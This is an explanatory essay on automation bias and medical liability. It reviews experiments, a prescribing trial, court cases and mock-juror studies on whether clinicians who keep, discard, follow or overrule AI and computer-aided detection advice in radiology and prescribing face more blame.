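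In one of the studies in that report, which did not vary accountability, 80 undergraduates worked through 100 events. Half had the aid, and they knew that it could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.4 of these, compared with 0.2 for students without it. It also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.9 of them. Even so, students with the aid responded correctly to more events overall (89 out of 100, compared with 84).

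Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested the effect of accountability in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), again with students rather than clinicians. Students showed less automation bias when they were held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. The researchers attributed missed events mainly to lapses in attention. They thought students followed the aid's wrong instructions partly because they did not consider other information and partly because they believed the aid's judgement was better than their own.

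This is the best experimental support for Dratsch's suggestion, but the task differs from radiology. The gauges were always right, so a student who looked at them could be certain that the aid was wrong, and a little more care was enough to prevent the error. Accountability can make a radiologist check more carefully too, but she has no instrument that is always right, and after a longer look at a crowded vessel on an X-ray she may still not know whether it is a tumour.

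Experienced professionals may also respond less to accountability than students do. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of highly automated airliners in simulated flights. Holding the pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance, but those who reported feeling accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern only in a later analysis, and it may simply mean that conscientious pilots both feel more accountable and check more. In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) also linked their result to whether participants saw themselves as accountable.

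Pilots already answer to airlines and regulators for their flying, which could explain why asking them to answer for their decisions in an experiment as well had little effect. Clinicians are also already accountable for their work. A radiologist signs every report, so a notice that the hospital will keep AI results might do little to make her more careful.

Little newer research exists to settle the point. In a thesis on accountability when people work with automation, Wilkins cites the 2000 experiment as evidence that accountability can improve performance, but finds surprisingly little research on how accountability works with modern technology.

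### Clinicians who had to type a reason

The strongest evidence on clinicians comes from a trial that Daniella Meeker and colleagues published in *JAMA* in 2016. It measured whether clinicians prescribed antibiotics to real patients with colds, bronchitis, influenza and similar infections, which antibiotics don't help. The advice came from simple rules in the electronic health record, not AI.

The trial included 248 clinicians at 47 primary care practices in Boston and Los Angeles. All of them received education on prescribing guidelines. The researchers randomly assigned each practice to receive any combination of three interventions, or none. "Suggested alternatives" suggested treatments other than antibiotics. "Peer comparison" sent clinicians emails comparing their prescribing with that of the colleagues who prescribed the fewest unnecessary antibiotics.

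The third intervention, "accountable justification", prompted clinicians to type a reason whenever they ordered an antibiotic for one of these infections, and warned them that the reason would appear in the patient's record. If they left the box empty, the record would show "No justification given". Clinicians who cancelled the antibiotic didn't have to give a reason.

In *Effects of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing in Primary Care*, Linder, Meeker and colleagues (2017) followed the practices for a year after the interventions ended. The table gives the percentage of visits at which clinicians prescribed an unnecessary antibiotic. The follow-up figures come from *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship*, an article by CIDRAP, an infectious-disease research centre at the University of Minnesota.

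| Group | Trial start | After 18 months | Change compared with control | Start of follow-up | A year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 24.1% | 13.1% | – | 14.2% | 11.8% |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | −5.0 points (not significant) | 7.4% | 8.8% |
| Accountable justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | −7.0 points | 6.1% | 10.2% |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | −5.2 points | 4.8% | 6.3% |

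The figures for the end of the trial and the start of the follow-up differ slightly, probably because the researchers used a different statistical model for the follow-up.

Unnecessary prescribing fell by 18 percentage points in the group that had to type a reason and by 11 points in the control practices, which received education alone. The difference of seven points is a substantial effect, but it is less than half of the group's total fall. *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* reports an earlier pilot of the same three interventions, in which the general decline was even larger. The rate fell from 24.7% to 5.2% in a year, with no significant link to any of the interventions. A hospital that started requiring typed reasons without a control group could easily credit them with a fall that would have happened anyway.

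Most of the benefit disappeared after the prompts stopped. The rate in the accountable justification group rose from 6.1% to 10.2% in a year while the control group's continued to fall, and by the end the two groups no longer differed significantly. Peer comparison still had a significant effect. Linder and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have quickly noticed that the prompts were gone, whereas peer comparison may have made careful prescribing part of how they saw themselves.

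The trial doesn't show which part of the prompt worked. The prompt reminded clinicians of the guideline, took time to answer and let others read their reasons. A prompt whose answers nobody else could see might have worked nearly as well. *Comparative Effects of Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions on Pediatric Antibiotic Prescribing*, a review of trials in children, found that interventions with accountability and feedback reduced unnecessary prescribing more consistently than other kinds. However, feedback on past prescribing is very different from a prompt at the moment of decision.

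A more serious limitation for AI advice is that the trial counted only visits at which the rule was right. The protocol, *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, starts from the idea that many clinicians already know the guidelines and prescribe unnecessarily for other reasons. The prompt therefore pushed them towards a decision they may well have known was correct. It reduced under-reliance on good advice, but the trial can't show how the same prompt would affect clinicians when the advice is wrong and they have good grounds to reject it.

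### What clinicians write when they override an alert

Ordinary prescribing software often asks doctors for a reason when they override a warning, but these reasons can be unreliable. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) checked 496 overrides of drug-interaction alerts against patients' records. They chose the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, so the results may not represent doctors in general.

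The researchers judged about two-thirds of the overrides appropriate. In 121 of these, the prescriber had promised to monitor the patient as recommended, but the records showed that this happened in only 43. In 78 of the 496 cases, prescribers reported that the patient had already taken the two drugs together, but the researchers found no evidence of it. Prescribers may have meant to monitor the patient when they promised to, but promising may also have been the quickest way to close the alert.

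A log of override reasons is therefore a weak guide to why clinicians disagreed with the software. Using such a log to decide whether an AI or its users were at fault, or to retrain the AI, would be risky without checking a sample against the patients' records. The antibiotic trial shows that asking for a reason can change a decision, but the reason doesn't have to be accurate for this to happen. For example, a clinician who finds the box annoying might cancel the order without entering a reason.

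### Justifying disagreement or justifying every decision

Accountability may have had opposite effects because some systems make people answer only for disagreeing with the advice. In the antibiotic trial, clinicians had to explain themselves only if they went against the rule. The students in the flight simulation were accountable for their overall performance or accuracy, so they could be criticised for following a wrong instruction as well as for ignoring a right one.

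Requiring clinicians to justify only their disagreements with an AI can give them a reason to follow advice they think is probably wrong. Suppose a clinician believes that an AI's verdict has a probability *q* of being right, and suppose that following a wrong verdict and rejecting a right one do equal harm, *L*. If she never has to explain her decision, she should follow the AI when *q* is above 50%. If she has to justify only disagreement, and doing so adds a burden *c* in time and worry, following has an expected loss of (1 − *q*)*L* and rejecting has an expected loss of *qL* + *c*. She then does better by following whenever *q* is above ½ − *c*/(2*L*). If *c* is a tenth of *L*, the threshold falls from 50% to 45%. If she has to justify every decision, *c* is added to both sides and the threshold stays at 50%.

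The duty to justify disagreement therefore changes her decision only when she is unsure, which in this example means she thinks the AI has a 45% to 50% chance of being right. If her estimates are accurate, the AI is wrong in most of these cases, and the duty makes her decisions worse. But it can improve them if she habitually underrates good advice. The antibiotic trial was probably closer to this second situation, because the guidelines were sound and clinicians were disregarding them too often.

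Antibiotic prescribing rose after the prompts ended, as one would expect if the prompts had worked mainly by making antibiotics more burdensome to prescribe. But clinicians could also have forgotten the guidelines.

Bernstein's experiment fits less well because the radiologists didn't have to justify anything, and the "keep" message covered all their answers, not only the disagreements. Disagreeing with the AI could have been riskier than agreeing only if, as Bernstein and his colleagues assume, the radiologists expected more blame for errors they made when disagreeing with the AI than for errors they made when agreeing with it.

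If blame is the main deterrent to rejecting AI advice, requiring clinicians to justify every decision would not fully remove the imbalance. A lawyer could still point to a rejected AI verdict, whatever the radiologist had written about the verdicts she accepted. Disagreeing would also take more effort, since explaining a disagreement takes longer than typing "agree with AI". And clinicians who had to write something for every image might soon paste in the same sentence each time. A more balanced rule might require clinicians to record their own findings before seeing the AI's verdict, then give a reason whenever their final answer differs from their first. They would have to explain changing their minds to match the AI, but could keep their original answer without explanation. The 1989 experiment suggests they might then defend their first reading too stubbornly.

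The evidence supports only parts of this explanation. The 2000 experiment showed that general accountability can reduce automation bias, but its participants were students. The 2016 trial showed that clinicians follow a rule more when they have to justify departing from it, but the rule was correct and no group had to justify every decision. As of October 2026, there is no known experiment comparing clinicians who must justify accepting AI advice with clinicians who must justify rejecting it. Such an experiment would need to include both right and wrong AI advice, because having to justify disagreement should increase agreement with both.

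## The dispute over saving computer marks on mammograms

Breast radiologists argued about whether to keep a computer's advice long before the current AI systems existed. The advice came from computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious areas on an image. Ulissey's *Computer-aided detection in mammography* reports that the first CAD unit for mammography went on sale in June 1998. Radiologists were supposed to read the mammogram without the software, then look again at any area it had marked. After signing the report, they could archive the marks or discard them.

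Most radiologists seem to have discarded the computer's marks. An engineer at R2 Technology, a vendor of computer-aided detection (CAD) software, told AuntMinnie (2005) that he believed radiologists had discarded over eight million CAD readings. They may have been reluctant to keep the marks partly because so many were false alarms. In early evaluations, R2's program marked around 90% of cancers, but it also placed an average of two marks on each patient's images. Since few women who are screened have cancer, an archive of marks would mainly show radiologists rejecting the computer's advice.

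### A computer reading in an Ohio courtroom

*Gray v. Fairview Gen. Hosp.* (2004), decided by the Ohio Court of Appeals, is the first known appellate decision on CAD evidence. Diane Gray had a routine mammogram in June 1998, which the radiologist David D'Andrea read as normal. Doctors diagnosed her with breast cancer in March 2000, and it later spread to her lungs. She sued, claiming that the 1998 images showed suspicious microcalcifications (tiny calcium deposits that can be a sign of cancer) and that D'Andrea should have called her back for more tests.

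At the trial in December 2002, hindsight weakened the evidence of both of Gray's experts. One had looked at her later mammograms before the one from 1998. The other admitted that she had noticed nothing suspicious on the 1998 images until she had seen the tumour on later ones. Michael Ulissey, a defence expert, had run the 1998 mammogram through CAD, which the later images could not influence, and it had marked nothing.

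Ulissey also testified that if the software leaves a calcium deposit unmarked, the chance that the film contains no malignant calcium is above 99%. Few screened women have malignant calcifications, so even a mediocre program would be right about nearly all the films it left unmarked. The 99% figure doesn't show how often the software misses early signs in women who turn out to have cancer.

The jury found for D'Andrea. Gray died in March 2003, and her estate continued an appeal that challenged Ulissey's evidence, first as hearsay. Hearsay is a statement a person made outside court, offered as proof of what it asserts. On 18 March 2004 the three appeal judges rejected this argument. They accepted that the absence of marks could be read as an assertion that there were no malignant calcifications, but said that a CAD device is not a person. They compared its output to the number shown by caller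 ID. Ulissey had only described, under oath, what he saw on the screen.

Gray also argued that nobody had shown the CAD analysis to be reliable, which is a separate question from whether it was hearsay, but her lawyers hadn't raised this at the trial. The judges therefore considered only whether admitting the evidence had been an exceptional error that made the trial unfair. They decided that it hadn't, because the rest of her case was weak, and explicitly left open whether the trial court should have excluded the testimony.

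R. James Brenner, a radiologist and lawyer, discussed the ruling in the *American Journal of Roentgenology* in January 2006 with Ulissey and Ronald Wilt, D'Andrea's lawyer. According to Ridley's *CAD results as evidence in Ohio trial*, they concluded that an appellate court had affirmed the use of CAD results as reliable supporting evidence, though not proof, of what counts as reasonable care. The word "reliable" overstates the ruling, and two of the three authors had worked for the winning side. They also concluded, with better support, that an unmarked CAD result can help a radiologist who didn't recall a patient, and that courts in other states might look to Ohio's reasoning.

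Those courts could also be stricter about computer-processed mammograms. In a New Jersey case from the same year, described by the law firm Archer Law, a plaintiff showed jurors digitised mammograms to simulate what the radiologist had seen through a magnifying lens. The appeal court ruled that the images were inadmissible without testimony establishing what they represented.

Gray's case involved no saved or discarded marks. Her mammogram was taken in the month the first CAD unit went on sale, and the defence produced the reading in evidence years later. The ruling therefore doesn't settle whether clinics have to keep marks, but it shows that discarding them won't necessarily keep CAD out of court, because an expert can run the software on the stored images.

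### Whether saved marks protect the radiologist

The experts AuntMinnie interviewed in 2005 mostly argued about how saved marks would look to a jury. Matthew Freedman, a radiologist who had testified in malpractice cases, recommended keeping them. If the software had marked a different area from where the cancer appeared, a radiologist could use the saved output to show how hard the cancer was to see. If it had marked the cancer, she could at least say she had examined the area carefully and made a mistake. Freedman thought this was easier to defend than missing data, which might suggest she was hiding something.

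Leonard Berlin, also a radiologist, expected jurors to be less forgiving and to assume that a radiologist had erred if the software had marked the place where a cancer later developed. He advised radiologists to state in the report that they had used CAD, but saw no obligation to keep the marks after signing it. Richard Anderson, the head of a large malpractice insurer, thought saved marks could help or harm a radiologist and told policyholders to use their judgement.

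| What the software did at the site of the missed cancer | If the clinic saved the output | If the clinic discarded it |
|---|---|---|
| Marked it | The patient's lawyer can argue that the radiologist ignored a warning; she can reply that she considered it | The patient's lawyer can allege that the clinic destroyed evidence |
| Did not mark it | The radiologist can argue that the cancer was hard to see | The radiologist loses this argument and may face the same allegation |

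Lawyers call the destruction of evidence "spoliation". Eliot Siegel, a radiologist at the University of Maryland, told the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging that if something that belongs in the medical record is missing, the jury must presume it was unfavourable. Discarding the marks could therefore be worse for a radiologist than keeping them, even when the software had missed the cancer too.

This argument works only if the marks belonged in the record. Berlin denied that they did in a 2015 exchange that Ridley (2015) described in *Tackling medicolegal concerns in PACS*. He compared a CAD mark to an informal chat with a colleague, which helps a radiologist reach a conclusion but doesn't become part of the file. Siegel and his colleague Jonathan Mezrich, a radiologist and lawyer, replied that radiologists charge for CAD but not for informal chats. They considered CAD closer to a formal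 consultation, and few radiologists would feel comfortable throwing away a consultant's written opinion.

Siegel and Mezrich's comparison of CAD to a formal consultant is the better analogy, at least where CAD appears on the bill. But a formal consultant gives reasons and can answer questions about them, whereas CAD marks came without an explanation or even a level of suspicion, as Siegel himself complained.

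Berlin also found it inconceivable that a judge would let anyone use a future version of CAD to rediagnose an old mammogram. The Ohio case is at least a partial counterexample, since the trial judge had allowed a new CAD reading of a mammogram that was more than four years old. However, the defence wanted that reading, and a judge might be more reluctant to let a patient's lawyer use newer software to show that a radiologist should have seen a cancer.

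Rerunning the software is also a poor substitute for the original marks. Thomas Greeson, a healthcare lawyer, pointed out to AuntMinnie that CAD could mark a spot on one run and not on the next, even with the same film and software. He argued against keeping marks for this reason, because the saved printout might come from the only one of several runs that marked the cancer. But if the radiologist saw that printout, it is still the best evidence of the advice she received. Later runs can only help show how detectable the cancer was.

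### Marks on cancers that radiologists had passed over

Ikeda, Birdwell and colleagues (2004), in *Computer-aided detection output on 172 subtle findings on normal mammograms*, provide some evidence of how often a saved mark would have counted against a radiologist. They collected 493 pairs of mammograms, each with a screening mammogram read as negative and a later one, taken an average of 14.6 months afterward, that showed cancer. Five radiologists then judged the earlier mammograms without knowing the outcome.

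The researchers ran CAD on earlier mammograms in which 172 cancers had left only subtle signs, so that at most two of the five radiologists would have recalled the woman. The percentages below come from Diagnostic Imaging's *Ignoring breast CAD findings need not breach standard of care*, and the counts are calculated from them.

| Radiologists who would have recalled the woman | Findings | Marked by CAD |
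|---|---|---|
| None of five | 82 | 29% (24) |
| One of five | 51 | 49% (25) |
| Two of five | 39 | 59% (23) |
| **All** | **172** | **42% (72)** |

The five radiologists judged 80% of the 172 areas benign or normal in appearance. Ikeda and her colleagues, who included Brenner, concluded that radiologists don't breach the standard of care by failing to act on a CAD mark in such an area. Brenner explained that the legal test for negligence is reasonableness, not accuracy. A radiologist who doesn't recall a patient with a truly suspicious lesion has to be able to justify that decision, whether or not the software marked the lesion.

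The conclusion is sensible, but the researchers almost guaranteed it by studying only findings that most of their five experts would have left alone. Employees of R2 Technology, a CAD vendor, also took part in the study, and the company had an interest in reassuring customers that ignoring marks wouldn't get them sued. A patient's lawyer could also use the fact that the marks weren't random. CAD marked findings about twice as often when two of the experts would have recalled the woman as when none would.

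The study also gives a rough idea of how often saved output would help or hurt a radiologist's defence, although the researchers didn't present it that way. Clinics have to choose a policy before they know which patients will sue. If all these women had sued and the clinics had saved the output, the records would have shown a mark on 72 of the cancers and no mark on the other 100. Leaving spoliation aside, saving the output would then have hurt radiologists overall only if a marked cancer damaged their defence more than 1.4 times as much as an unmarked one helped it. Nobody in the dispute had measured either effect, although researchers have since tested how mock jurors react to such evidence.

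These odds may be worse for radiologists today. Green Prophet's *AI is finding cancer tumors faster* (2026) describes a review of studies that ran AI on the earlier mammograms of women who were diagnosed with breast cancer between screenings. Where the earlier mammogram showed subtle signs, the AI identified between 5% and 78% of the cancers, depending on the system and the study's methods. With a system at the upper end of that range, a saved output would usually show that the AI had flagged the cancer.

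### When the software marked nothing

If the radiologist saw the software's output before making her decision, the missing mark may have contributed to her mistake, even though an unmarked image looks like good evidence for the defence, as it did in Ohio. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, studied this effect with British breast-screening staff.

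Twenty readers examined 60 sets of mammograms with CAD output. Thirty of the sets contained cancer, and the researchers had chosen these so that CAD missed 20 of the cancers, either by marking nothing or by marking only the wrong places. The readers had used the same software in an earlier trial, where it missed about 30% of cancers, and the researchers tried to hide that it was now doing much worse. On average, the readers recalled only 52% of the cancers. To find out whether the images were simply too difficult, the researchers then showed them to 19 other readers without CAD.

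Under test conditions, when the software had left a cancer case unmarked, clinicians reading with CAD recalled 21% of the cancers and those reading without it recalled 46%. The researchers planned the group without CAD only after seeing the first group's results, so they couldn't assign readers at random. But the group with CAD contained 12 radiologists and the other only six, so a lack of qualifications is unlikely to explain why the CAD group did worse. In the more recent British experiment, the ten readers' sensitivity also dropped sharply on cancers that an AI had failed to mark.

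In the Ohio case, D'Andrea's reading and the CAD result were independent, so the absence of a mark was some evidence that the cancer had been hard to see. The two are not independent when a radiologist has the output in front of her. A saved result with no marks could still support her defence, but a patient's lawyer could argue that she had relied on the software and looked less carefully.

### Fear of lawsuits and what radiologists did about it

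In 2013 Mezrich and Siegel surveyed radiologists through the Society of Breast Imaging's website and Diagnostic Imaging's subscriber list. Their paper, *Legal Ramifications of Computer Aided Detection in Mammography* (2013), reports 45 responses. Only 24% of respondents routinely archived CAD output in PACS, while 71% rarely or never did. Most respondents (82%) worried that archived marks might lead to more lawsuits or greater liability. Siegel's 2015 talk counted 47 respondents and gave slightly different percentages.

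With so few volunteers, the survey is only a rough guide to what breast radiologists did. It also doesn't show that clinics discarded marks out of fear. Some may have done so because storing them was inconvenient or because the vendor had set up the software that way.

When Mezrich and Siegel invited people to take part in their survey, they mentioned that doctors might feel obliged to follow up questionable CAD findings as "defensive medicine". The published results don't include a figure for this, so they don't show whether fear of lawsuits changed which patients radiologists recalled. The closest figures are that 62% of respondents rarely or never changed a reading because of CAD and 36% sometimes did, but a radiologist might change her reading because the mark was right, because she feared a lawsuit, or both.

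Other surveys show that the fear was common. In a 2006 survey reported by Diagnostic Imaging, radiologists on average estimated a 35% chance of facing a mammography lawsuit within five years, which did not match their actual experience of lawsuits. In another, discussed in AuntMinnie's *Breast rads believe malpractice fears prompt more recalls*, radiologists thought that malpractice concerns influenced their colleagues' recommendations more than their own. This could be because people underestimate the effect of fear on themselves or because they overestimate its effect on others. All these surveys collected opinions, so they can't replace a measurement of decisions like the one Bernstein and his colleagues attempted.

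### The same argument in 2026

Breast radiologists still disagree about whether to save AI output. Hall (2026), in *The Reading Room Podcast*, reports a discussion between three of them, two of whom use AI software for breast ultrasound. Manisha Bahl's group at Massachusetts General Hospital decided not to save the software's output. The software assesses only the current images, so it may recommend a biopsy of a mass that Bahl knows has been stable for a year. Her group worried that saved output would confuse patients. They also thought that saving it would require them to explain in their reports when and why they had disagreed with the AI, which seemed unnecessary.

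Bahl's second reason resembles the duty to justify disagreeing with the AI but not agreeing with it, which could push an unsure clinician towards the AI's advice. Her group avoids that pressure by not saving the output. But a later radiologist then can't see what the AI recommended, and the hospital loses an easy way to check how often the AI was right.

Amy Patel's hospital in Missouri saves the output in PACS, partly to audit the software's effects. Wendie Berg, of the University of Pittsburgh, agreed that documentation is important for monitoring and added that algorithms change quickly. A newer version may give a different result for the same images in a month or a year, and a radiologist who hasn't saved the original result can't prove what it was.

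The manufacturer of the CAD program in Alberdi's experiments produced at least two new versions of its algorithms after the original trial began, so the researchers had to make sure they used the old one. In 2015 Siegel recommended recording the software version with the saved marks. The version number alone isn't enough, because a hospital may no longer have access to the old software, and a new version could mark a cancer that the original left unmarked. If the original output wasn't saved, a radiologist might then be asked why she ignored a mark that the program hadn't shown her.

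## How mock jurors judge a radiologist who disagreed with the AI

In the mammography dispute, Leonard Berlin expected jurors to assume that a radiologist had erred if saved software output marked the place where a cancer later developed. Researchers have since put similar cases to members of the public, and the results mostly support him. Mock jurors sided with the patient more often when an AI system had found what the radiologist missed. They were more forgiving if they learned how often the AI was wrong, or that the radiologist had read the scan once before seeing the AI's result. The cases were invented, and the studies don't show whether fear of such judgements makes clinicians follow AI advice.

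### Verdicts on a missed brain bleed and a missed cancer

Michael Bernstein and Grayson Baird, who had worked on the experiment with kept and deleted AI results, published a juror study with colleagues in *NEJM AI* in May 2025. Of the 1,334 US adults who took part, 652 read about a radiologist who missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. The other 682 read about one who missed a cancer in a patient's chest, which delayed treatment and led to the patient's death.

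Participants read one of five versions of their case, assigned at random, and then decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. A "no" counted as siding with the plaintiff, meaning the patient or the family. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the results:

| What participants read about the AI | Sided with plaintiff, brain bleed | Sided with plaintiff, cancer |
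|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its "normal" verdicts are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, and 50% of its "abnormal" verdicts are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Support for the radiologist was about 17 percentage points lower in the bleed case (p = 0.01) and 13 or 14 points lower in the cancer case when the AI had found the disease than in the version without AI. If the five groups in each case were about equal in size, each had about 130 people, and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 28 points for the bleed and from 3 to 24 for the cancer.

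When the AI had also missed the disease, mock jurors were slightly less likely to side with the plaintiff than when no AI was used. The difference was not significant for the bleed (p = 0.33) or the cancer (p = 0.77, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*, 2025).

Bernstein explained his earlier experiment by assuming that radiologists expect more blame for a mistake when they disagree with the AI than when they agree with it. Mock jurors did assign blame that way. In the bleed case, 72.9% sided with the plaintiff when the radiologist had overruled the AI, compared with 50.0% when the AI had made the same mistake. In the cancer case, the figures were 78.7% and 63.5%.

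However, every radiologist in these stories had called a diseased patient normal. The results therefore show that overruling an AI that calls a scan abnormal is risky. They don't show how jurors would treat a radiologist who overruled a "normal" verdict and caused unnecessary treatment, or one who harmed a patient by going along with a false alarm. A radiologist who knew these results would have a reason to defer to "abnormal" verdicts but little reason to defer to "normal" ones. That pattern did not appear in the experiment with kept and deleted results.

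### How error rates changed the verdicts

Two of the versions gave an error rate for the AI. The false discovery rate is the share of "abnormal" verdicts that are wrong, and the false omission rate is the share of "normal" verdicts that are wrong. In an invented example, an AI system reads 1,000 head scans:

| AI verdict | Patient has a bleed | Patient has no bleed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 50 | 50 | 100 |
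| Normal | 9 | 891 | 900 |

Half of the 100 "abnormal" verdicts are wrong, so the false discovery rate is 50%. Nine of the 900 "normal" verdicts are wrong, so the false omission rate is 1%. Bernstein and his colleagues gave their participants these rates. The false discovery rate is high because few of the patients have a bleed. The AI still finds 85% of the bleeds and correctly clears 95% of the patients without one.

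In the bleed case, when the radiologist had overruled the AI, telling mock jurors the AI's false discovery rate lowered support for the plaintiff by 24 points, to slightly below its level without AI. When the AI had also missed the bleed, telling them its false omission rate lowered support by 16 points. In the cancer case, the reductions were only six and seven points, and could easily have arisen by chance in groups of this size. The researchers suggested that participants may have seen the two diseases, or the severity of the outcomes, differently.

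The jurors' leniency is understandable, but the numbers don't fully justify it. The AI in the example misses nine of the 59 bleeds, or 15%, so a false omission rate of 1% doesn't show that a bleed it missed was nearly invisible, though it may seem to. The 99% figure Michael Ulissey gave at the Ohio trial had the same weakness.

A patient's lawyer could also use the false discovery rate against the radiologist. Only 6% of the patients in the example have a bleed, but 50% of those the AI flags do. A radiologist who knows this has good reason to look again at a flagged scan before calling it normal.

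The false discovery rate and false omission rate also depend on how common the condition is among the patients. If the same AI read scans from a group in which one patient in five had a bleed, its false discovery rate would fall to about 20% and its false omission rate would rise to about 4%. Opposing experts could each choose the patient group that suited their side. A hospital that had logged the AI's verdicts and checked them against the patients' final diagnoses could give the court figures for its own patients. The declaration that the Royal College of Radiologists wants with each finding would be less useful here, because it gives sensitivity and specificity, and the court would also need the share of patients who have the disease to calculate the other two rates.

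Bernstein and his colleagues think telling people that an AI is imperfect may make them more tolerant of a radiologist's perceptual errors. Participants may instead have treated the AI's error rates as evidence, reasoning that it is more excusable to ignore an unreliable alarm. The study can't distinguish these explanations because it used only one value for each rate, and both values favoured the defence. Repeating it with an AI that was wrong in only 5% of its "abnormal" verdicts would help distinguish them. Disclosing that figure should still help the radiologist if any reminder of error makes jurors tolerant, but should hurt her if they weigh it as evidence. Until someone tests this, a radiologist with a very accurate AI can't count on its error rate to help her in court.

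### What the verdicts mean for saved output

The table of verdicts helps answer a question the mammography dispute left open, which is whether saving the software's output hurts radiologists' legal defence overall. In Debra Ikeda's study of subtle cancers, it would have done so only if a mark damaged their defence more than 1.4 times as much as its absence helped.

| Case | Lost if the AI found the disease | Gained if the AI missed it | Ratio |
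|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, no error rates | 13.5 points | 1.7 points | 7.9 |
| Brain bleed, no error rates | 16.6 points | 6.3 points | 2.6 |
| Cancer, error rates given | 7.9 points | 8.8 points | 0.9 |
| Brain bleed, error rates given | None (7.5 points gained) | 22.3 points | – |

On these figures, saving the AI's output hurts radiologists as a group if jurors see it alone, and helps them if jurors also hear error rates like those in the study. The ratios are very rough because the gains of 1.7 and 6.3 points could be zero. The baseline is also a radiologist who used no AI, whereas a clinic that discards the output has still used it. A jury might be harsher on a clinic that consulted an AI and then deleted its answer, but none of the five versions described that situation.

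### Reading the scan before seeing the AI's result

Bernstein's group then asked whether jurors care about how the radiologist worked, in a study published in *Nature Health* on 10 March 2026 (Penn State Health News, *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 2026). *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a preprint, describes the case in its abstract. A 50-year-old arrives at an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms and has a CT scan to check for bleeding. The AI correctly flags the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist finds no bleeding. The patient receives t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots, and suffers irreversible brain damage.

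The 282 participants were told that the radiologist had read the scan either once, after seeing the AI's result, or twice, first without the result and then with it. Of the 142 people told of a single reading, 106 (74.7%) sided with the plaintiff, compared with 74 of the 140 (52.9%) told of two readings (p = 0.0002). These figures are close to those in the earlier bleed case, where 72.9% sided with the plaintiff when the radiologist had overruled the AI and 56.3% when there was no AI. Reading the scan first without the AI may therefore remove most of the penalty for disagreeing with it, although the two studies used different participants and texts.

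It is less clear why the second reading helped. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that jurors may see a single reading as passive deference to the machine, but this doesn't fit well, since the radiologist in the single-reading version had overruled the machine. Participants may have thought that a radiologist who looks twice is more careful, or they may have valued an opinion formed without the AI. The experiment can't separate these possibilities because the version with the independent opinion also had the extra reading. A third version, in which the radiologist read the scan twice after seeing the flag, could have separated them. The preprint's conclusion allows for both explanations.

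The preprint's abstract describes two readings but mentions no written record of the first. Participants learned about the first reading from the story and had no reason to doubt it. In a real trial, the patient's lawyer could suggest that the radiologist had seen the AI's flag from the start. A time-stamped note made before the AI's result appeared would be much better evidence of an independent first reading than her memory. The study therefore supports documenting the first reading only indirectly, because it doesn't show that jurors give any extra credit for the document itself.

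Such a note would also record that the radiologist kept to her opinion after a warning. The results suggest that this record needn't lead jurors to judge her more harshly, because in both versions the AI was right and the participants knew she had disagreed with it. The results don't show whether a first reading helps her when the AI has also missed the disease.

The first reading is independent only if hospitals hide the AI's finding in the worklist as well as on the image. Bernstein and his colleagues acknowledge that two readings may take longer than one, but argue that the practice should, in theory, reduce automation bias and so presumably improve accuracy. But in Filippo Pesapane's mammography study, radiologists often switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one even after making their own first reading, so the practice may help patients much less than it helps radiologists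 in court.

### Accepting or rejecting advice about treatment

Older experiments compared a doctor who accepts an AI's advice with one who rejects the same advice, a comparison missing from the radiology cases. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) described a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an AI system to recommend a chemotherapy dose. The AI recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg every three weeks or a non-standard 4,500 mg. The physician either accepted the recommendation or rejected it and gave the other dose. In all four versions, the treatment harmed the patient.

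Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the decision, with higher ratings implying less liability. The researchers collected responses in March 2020 and analysed 1,356 of them after excluding 693 people who had failed comprehension checks. The exclusions left groups of uneven size, from 284 to 401 people, which could have biased the comparison, but the results held when the excluded people were included.

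In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians, surveyed in 2023 and 2024. They included physicians because German courts appoint independent medical experts, whose opinions often decide cases. The table gives the average ratings.

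| AI's advice and the physician's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, later study | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Non-standard dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

The paper prints the 6.07 as 60.07, but its other statistics show that this is a misprint.

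When the AI recommended the standard dose, all four groups rated accepting it as clearly more reasonable than rejecting it. When it recommended the non-standard dose, the difference was small or not significant. A physician given non-standard advice could look reasonable by following the AI or by following usual practice, but she couldn't do both. Tobia and his colleagues conclude that rejecting such advice doesn't make her safer.

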